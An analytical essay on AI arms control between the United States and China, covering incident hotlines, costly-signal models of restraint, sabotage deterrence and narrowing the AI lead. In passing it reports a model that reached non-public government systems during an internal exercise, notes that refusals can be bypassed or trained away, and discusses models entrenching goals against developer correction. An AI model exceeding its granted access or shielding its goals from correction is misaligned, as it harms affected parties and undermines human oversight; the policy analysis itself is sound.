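| Notice of large exercises | Whether size and place match the notice | The exercise's purpose |

The limits that governments have announced are in the first two rows. They may have chosen promises they could break without being seen, or they may have chosen human control because it worries voters and generals most, and a rival happens to be unable to observe it. A skeptic cannot tell which explanation is right from the promises alone, but could learn something by proposing a limit that can be observed and watching how the other side responds.

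### The case for promises nobody can check

Shoker and colleagues argue for confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of war without limiting weapons, for example by exchanging data or announcing missile tests. (Two of the four authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote this.) Because these measures are not legally binding, states can adopt them without trusting each other much, and can withdraw them in protest. Their best example is Russia, which kept telling the United States about missile launches after it invaded Ukraine. Fujimoto and Benz think that it may be too early for arms control on AI, since governments are still working out what they want from the technology, but that confidence-building measures could come first.

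Statements that a rival can't verify can still be informative when the speaker has no reason to lie. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road believe each other's indicators because neither wants a crash. Governments are in a similar position when an AI system does something that nobody ordered. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model, during an internal exercise, got into non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. If a similar intrusion hit a Chinese ministry, both Washington and Beijing would want Beijing to know that it was an accident.

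A hotline works best when the other side can check the message against what it sees. On June 8, 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the new hotline to tell Moscow that US aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Soviet vessels nearby could watch where the planes went.

Without such a comparison, a claim of accident is weak evidence, because an attacker would make it too. Suppose a drone sinks a patrol boat, and the boat's owner initially sees a 30% chance that the drone malfunctioned. If the other side calls it a malfunction, that figure should stay at 30%. Shoker and colleagues propose that states disclose known weaknesses in their systems beforehand, to make later claims of malfunction more credible. If half of states with such a fault had disclosed it a year earlier, and only 5% of states planning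 an attack had prepared the excuse that far ahead, a disclosure would raise the figure from 30% to 81%. But an enemy could also learn from the disclosure how to make the drone fail, so a military would have to fix the worst faults before admitting to them.

Shoker and colleagues also propose joint testing, in which experts from two countries would try to make a model misbehave and watch the results together, without learning how its makers built it. They concede that testers see only part of what a model can do. The tested model may also differ from the one deployed. Joint tests would mainly give both sides shared terms for describing failures, which the incident channel lacks.

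### The case that they mislead

Confidence-building measures have sometimes helped hide the activity they were supposed to rule out. From 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention sent each other yearly declarations about their laboratories. The Soviet Union took part while running a huge secret germ weapons programme, so anyone reassured by its declarations was worse off than if they had not read them.

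Thresholds also encourage evasion. European states, the United States and Russia had agreed to announce large exercises 42 days in advance and to invite observers if at least 13,000 troops took part. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise, but NATO officials believed the true number was much higher. Until shortly before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russia described some of its forces around the country as being on exercises. If an incident channel required alerts only for "serious" AI incidents, a state could similarly avoid sending an alert by classifying an incident as less serious.

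The freedom to withdraw, which Shoker and colleagues count as an advantage, is a weakness in a crisis, because a state that closes a channel to show its anger will often do so when the channel would be most useful. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, for example, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

Another risk is that leaders present talks as limits. Bessent listed the Shenzhen understanding among the main achievements of Trump's trip. A citizen who heard that could reasonably think the two countries had restricted autonomous weapons, even though they had not defined such weapons or provided a way to find out whether either side used them. That belief may reduce the pressure to negotiate something better.

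Confidence-building measures are useful for accidents, where both sides gain from the truth, and some of them can produce evidence. Russia's launch notices are credible because American satellites detect the launches anyway and would expose a false notice. Alerts sent through an AI incident channel could be checked in a similar way if they had to include details that the receiving state could match against its own network records, such as the addresses an intruding agent used and the time it was shut down. An attacker could supply those details too, so they would not prove that the intrusion was an accident. But they would help the victim remove the intruder, so a state that meant to attack would be reluctant to share them.

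## Can a state credibly promise not to exploit an overwhelming AI lead?

Governments' promises about military AI mostly concern weapons and command systems that exist or soon will. Promising credibly not to exploit a lead that nobody has yet is harder. If one country's AI outperformed people at nearly all mental work well before any other country's did, that country might become so good at designing weapons, breaking into networks and manipulating foreign politics that no rival could resist it. Some strategists call this a decisive strategic advantage. A rival that saw this advantage coming might attack while it still could, so the leading country would gain from convincing rivals that it would not abuse its lead.

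Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could credibly promise not to exploit an overwhelming AI lead. Under the narrow promise they consider, the United States would not threaten another country's survival, even with AI that made this easy, but could otherwise compete as it does now. The government would have to make the promise, although companies build the AI, because the military would buy what it needed from them. Rivals may also see little difference between the companies and the government. Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's program that mastered the board game Go as a sign of American state power.

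### Why a growing lead can cause a war

War destroys part of what two states are fighting over, so both would always prefer some settlement to fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why they may fight anyway, even if each knows everything about the other. A state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to today's settlement, because it will be able to demand a better one later. Its rival may prefer to fight before that happens.

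Suppose a war now would destroy 20% of everything the two states have to divide, and the declining state has a 70% chance of winning the rest. Fighting is worth 70% × 80%, or 56% of the total, to it. If it waits until its chance of winning has fallen to 30%, the other state could get 56% by fighting and will accept no less. The declining state would be left with 44%, so it does better to fight now. If its chance were going to fall only to 50%, it would keep 60% by waiting and would leave the other state alone. For patient states, Powell's condition for war in this simple case is:

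fall in the declining state's chance of winning > share that war destroys ÷ share that survives

A war that would destroy 20% of everything becomes worthwhile for a state when waiting would lower its chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half of everything, no fall in that chance is large enough to justify it. This gives reason to doubt that China or Russia would start a nuclear war over AI. But sabotaging a data centre destroys much less than a war, so a much smaller shift in power could provoke it.

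Powell also argues that better information does not always prevent war. In his reading, Britain went to war in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. Even if a state leading in AI opened its files and proved that it meant no harm today, a rival could still fear what that state would want once nobody could stop it.

A state may also attack because deterring its rival forever would cost more than a war. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote that the expense of permanent deterrence might force the United States to consider whether to "initiate war at the most propitious moment". The United States never started such a war, which is some evidence against expecting an AI race to end in a preventive attack.

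### What a penalty has to outweigh

Patell and Guest see two main difficulties for a promise of restraint, and use a formal model to show how each works. The gains from breaking the promise may grow until they far exceed any penalty agreed today, and the leaders who made it may be replaced or change their minds.

The leader makes its promise and may attach a cost to it. The rival then decides whether to attack, without knowing whether the leader is aggressive or restrained. If the rival does not attack, the leader obtains its overwhelming lead and chooses whether to use it against the rival. Only an aggressive leader would gain from doing so.

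Suppose domination is worth 30 to an aggressive leader, and that breaking the promise would bring a penalty of 20. The leader would break it and come out 10 ahead. With a penalty of 40 it would lose 10 by breaking the promise, so it would keep it. Now suppose that AI makes the lead far more valuable and domination is worth 300:

| Penalty | Domination is worth 30 | Domination is worth 300 |
|---|---|---|
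| 20 | Breaks the promise, gains 10 | Breaks the promise, gains 280 |
| 40 | Keeps the promise, since breaking it would lose 10 | Breaks the promise, gains 260 |

The penalty for breaking the promise may also matter less as the gain grows. A sum that hurts today may be trivial to a country that AI has made enormously rich. Other countries normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but a dominant state may no longer need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think a ruined reputation would still hurt the United States, which could otherwise grow rich and admired without dominating anyone, but that this probably wouldn't be enough to deter it.

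In the model, a leader cannot show that it is restrained by spending money in advance, or in instalments that it owes whatever it does. If a war would cost the leader 20, a restrained leader would spend up to 20 to avoid it. An aggressive leader would spend up to 50, because it would also gain domination worth 30. Any sum that was more than an aggressive leader would spend would therefore also be more than a restrained one would spend, as with the company that planned to sell its customers' data.

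A penalty or a forfeited deposit can work if the leader would lose at least as much by breaking the promise as it would gain. Both kinds of leader would then accept the arrangement and keep their word, so the rival could rely on the promise without learning which kind it faced.

The result changes if an aggressive leader also fears that its rival will catch up. Suppose it expects to lose 25 by leaving its lead unused. A penalty of 40 no longer restrains it, because it would lose only 10 on balance by breaking the promise. If the penalty were above 50, it would refuse to sign, because it would lose 20 in a war and more than that by either keeping or breaking the promise. Its refusal would reveal that it was aggressive, and the rival would attack.

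The second difficulty is that an aggressive government may replace a restrained one. Suppose a rival would lose 20 in a war now and 100 if the leading state came to dominate it. The rival should hold back as long as it sees no more than a 20% chance of domination. If the leading state's current government is restrained but each change of government has a 10% chance of bringing in an aggressive one, the chance that at least one of the next three is aggressive is about 27%. A rival that expected the lead to last that long would attack even if it trusted the current government.

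Patell and Guest apply this argument to a leader that has already accepted a penalty large enough to stop an aggressive government. This appears to be a mistake, because the same penalty would also stop an aggressive successor. A change of government matters when the penalty is too small to deter the worst government that might take office, or when that government could cancel it before breaking the promise. The penalty therefore has to be both large and hard to repeal.

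### Laws and model specifications

American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications. This would repeat promises the United States has already made in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. A government rule could add a public procedure for changing the provision and limit who may use a model without it. This would make abuse somewhat slower and more embarrassing.

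A more ambitious version would make models refuse to help threaten a country's survival, whoever asked. This would be a foreclosure guarantee, which removes an option instead of making it less attractive. But users regularly get models to do things that developers trained them not to do, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply train a refusal away. To trust this guarantee, a rival would have to check every capable model, including any it did not know about. The refusals also would not stop a state from using a weapon that an AI had already helped to invent for some other reason.

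A model that refuses to threaten other countries could still help build a successor that would not refuse. Patell and Guest suggest that each generation could insist on passing the rule against such threats to the next. They are wary of this because a system that protected its goals from its developers would be harder to correct if those goals turned out to be wrong. Someone could also use the same method to make bad goals permanent.

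The US government is unlikely to buy models that could refuse its orders. It labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over two contractual bans, and it argued that the company might train its own moral judgments into future versions of Claude. If the Pentagon reversed itself and bought such models, that would be much better evidence of restraint than the specification.

Congress could make it harder for a president to strike first. Presidents have often ordered limited attacks without its approval, and the Trump administration held that the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear programme did not need it. The War Powers Resolution requires a report within 48 hours and an end to unapproved hostilities within 60 days, but an attack with advanced AI might be over before the report was due. Lawmakers proposed replacements in 2014, 2021 and 2023, but none passed. The 2014 bill covered combat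 "involving members of the armed forces" that lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to, so it might not have covered a quick attack by machines.

A president could also use covert action to get round Congress. The president normally has to notify the intelligence committees before it begins, but can tell only eight senior members in extraordinary circumstances, or tell Congress afterwards. Patell and Guest propose setting a fixed deadline for late reports and informing more committees. A rival could read such a law and would notice if it were repealed. The law would make it harder for a few people to decide on an attack in secret, but Congress might still approve one, and voters might not punish a president whose attack succeeded.

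The weapons most likely to frighten a rival would probably be in special access programmes, which protect the Pentagon's most sensitive technology. The defense secretary can waive normal reporting on a programme, so that only a few senior members of Congress and their staff hear about it. Patell and Guest propose ending such waivers for weapons derived from AI. They also propose that the Pentagon declare it would use these weapons only in response to aggression. These steps would help Congress more than they would help a rival, because members could not share what they learned. They could also backfire by convincing the rival that such weapons were on the way.

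Each of these measures is weak alone, and Patell and Guest hope that several together may be enough. But combining them would help less than their number suggests if one president and a friendly Congress could undo them all within weeks. Appointing officials with a record of restraint has the same limitation, since the next president can replace them.

What officials say also affects whether rivals believe such a promise, even if reassurances are easy to give. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop human-level AI first. A Chinese official could quote both to argue that the United States would dominate its rivals, though neither proves that it would.

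### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also describe stronger measures, which they consider speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country that it does not control and use them over the network. If the United States threatened a rival's survival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The chips could stay abroad indefinitely because the United States could keep using them, whereas a cash deposit would have to be returned one day, and the United States could then break its promise without losing the money.

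The chips would need to be valuable enough to outweigh the gains from domination, and Patell and Guest concede that handing over enough of them may be politically impossible. A powerful leader might also take them back by force, but it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time, because the host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw the rival come under attack.

The chips may also have already helped to design the decisive weapon by then, in which case losing them would hurt the leader less. American companies would worry that the host might steal the models running on the chips. The host would also have to be a country that the rival trusted to act and the United States trusted not to act without cause.

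Some weapons might be built so that they can only defend. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed such "active shields" in 1986, and a modern version might fire only after detecting an attack. The locks that stop anyone from firing an American nuclear weapon without authorisation are a partial precedent, although they restrain individuals, not the government. A rival would have to be sure that the shields were genuine, that nobody could remove the restriction, and that the United States did not have enough ordinary weapons to attack without the shields.

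A shield that has to detect whether its owner is under attack can also be fooled. The owner might fake an attack to use it, and an enemy might hide a real one. Restrictions based on location are simpler. A missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace needs only data on its position, though someone could try to falsify that too.

Even a purely defensive weapon may alarm a rival. With a near-perfect missile shield, a country could strike first using other weapons and then block the retaliation. Rendall and colleagues list this among the ways AI might undermine nuclear deterrence. A shield would reassure a rival only if the rival could still retaliate.

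Automatic degradation would punish a first strike without anyone having to decide to do so. For example, a device might cut the power to the attacker's important military data centres if it detected a strike. Patell and Guest compare this with the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in 2025, but Russia and China rejected the result. Even that automatic penalty needed governments willing to carry it out, whereas a physical mechanism would not.

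The device would also create a new risk, because an enemy could fake the signal that sets it off and cripple American defences. A larger penalty would make a false trigger more harmful. A penalty meant to cancel out a gain of 300 has to impose a loss of 300, and if the device had a 1% chance of going off wrongly each year, the United States would have an almost 10% chance of suffering that loss within a decade. The government could also build new AI systems without the device. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept measures like these today, and they are not sure that it should.

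### How much reassurance does a rival need?

These difficulties are greatest when a rival is certain that the United States will get an overwhelming lead. Patell and Guest think real governments will be much less sure, and that this makes the task easier.

With the earlier figures, a rival should attack only if it sees more than a 20% chance of being dominated. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the United States would abuse an overwhelming lead. If it is certain the United States will gain such a lead, it will attack unless something lowers that 60% to 20%. But if it sees only a 50% chance that such a lead is possible, and a 60% chance that the United States would get it first, the chance of being dominated is 50% × 60% × 60%, or 18%. Modest measures might then keep that chance comfortably below 20%.

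The rival may also expect to catch up. A promise would then have to hold only until it did, so a deposit with an end date would be more useful. But a rival that could disrupt American AI by sabotage, losing 5 instead of 20, would have reason to do so if it put the chance of exploitation above 5%. That estimate may also rise quickly as AI improves, so measures that are sufficient now may not be later.

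An overwhelming lead may not be possible, because the leader would have to find or stop nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons to keep retaliation to a level it could bear. Fearon, whose work on costly signals underlies Patell and Guest's model, thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts even if superhuman AI planned them. Others argue that spies would soon copy any breakthrough. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike can make a government quick to attack in a crisis. Governments can't count AI systems as they count missiles, so two rivals may disagree about who is ahead, and both may expect to win.

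Some Americans would object that reassurance is a concession to adversaries. Patell and Guest answer that reassurance is meant to spare the United States a war, and point out that during the Cold War the country sometimes chose nuclear forces that made war less likely over forces better suited to winning one. This is a good reason for the leading state to offer reassurance if it values avoiding war more than keeping the option to dominate.

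### Threatening sabotage instead

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to rely on threats, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each power would be ready to sabotage any foreign AI project that looked like a bid for dominance, and would expect the same in return. The attacks could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres.

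*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) on the grounds that no state could trust a rival's promise about superhuman AI. Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of deliberately building such trust. Still, MAIM has an important advantage over a promise, because the rival acts while it is still strong enough to and so does not have to predict how the leader would use an overwhelming lead.

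Threats of sabotage also depend on credible promises, however. RUSI's *Reassurance in the Age of AI* quotes Schelling's remark that "One more step and I shoot" deters only alongside "And if you stop, I won't". A government would need to believe that its rival would not sabotage its project even after it had halted work. Critics led by Iskander Rehman of RAND make a related objection, that a government loses about as much by halting a project as by having it sabotaged, so the threat may not deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined government would at least have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow the project and reveal the government's intentions.

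The threat also needs a line that both sides can recognise. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at fully automated AI research, in which large numbers of AI systems design their successors without human help. They argue that the line need not be exact, since no country has taken down the American power grid even though nobody knows exactly what would provoke retaliation. But automated research is not visible in the way a blackout is. Even with full access to its own models, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that one had crossed a threshold of this kind. A foreign intelligence agency would know much less, and a wrong guess could start the conflict that the threats were meant to prevent.

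Better security for AI projects could make things worse. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that if the projects became very hard to sabotage, missile attacks would be the only threat left. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to avoid protecting their projects so heavily. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences and so remained vulnerable to each other.

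Hendrycks and Khoja also say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race would bring. They are partly right, because a frightened government could attack a data centre even without the theory. But they also hope that governments will come to see such sabotage as legitimate self-defence, which would remove one reason not to try it. An open channel for discussing suspicious projects would be useful under either approach, and the one that Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up for AI incidents could be a start.

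### Keeping the gap small

The leader could also avoid getting too far ahead by sharing some of its advances, slowing down, or joining an agreement not to build AI above a certain level. In Powell's terms, this reduces the shift in power, so the leader has less to promise. Chips with built-in limits might one day hold both sides to an agreed margin.

If the leader shared its advances, a rival would have less to fear. But the leader would have to trust the rival not to race ahead in secret, and how well it could check would depend on the methods for finding undeclared chips. Sharing could also spread dangerous abilities, such as help with making biological weapons. Patell and Guest do not compare the drawbacks of sharing with those of restraint, and list the comparison as a subject for further research.

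Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superhuman AI. If they are right, the United States would risk less by slowing down than its politicians usually assume. They also warn that the winner of a race might lose control of its AI. A government that lost control could not keep its promises to other governments, even if it wanted to.

Poor security at AI companies may already be keeping the gap between rivals smaller. Hendrycks and Khoja describe it as remarkably lax at most laboratories, so a capable state could probably steal a leading model. In 2023 the companies promised the White House that they would protect their model weights better. Doing so would have benefits, such as keeping dangerous models from criminals, but a rival that had counted on copying any breakthrough would then have more to fear from one.
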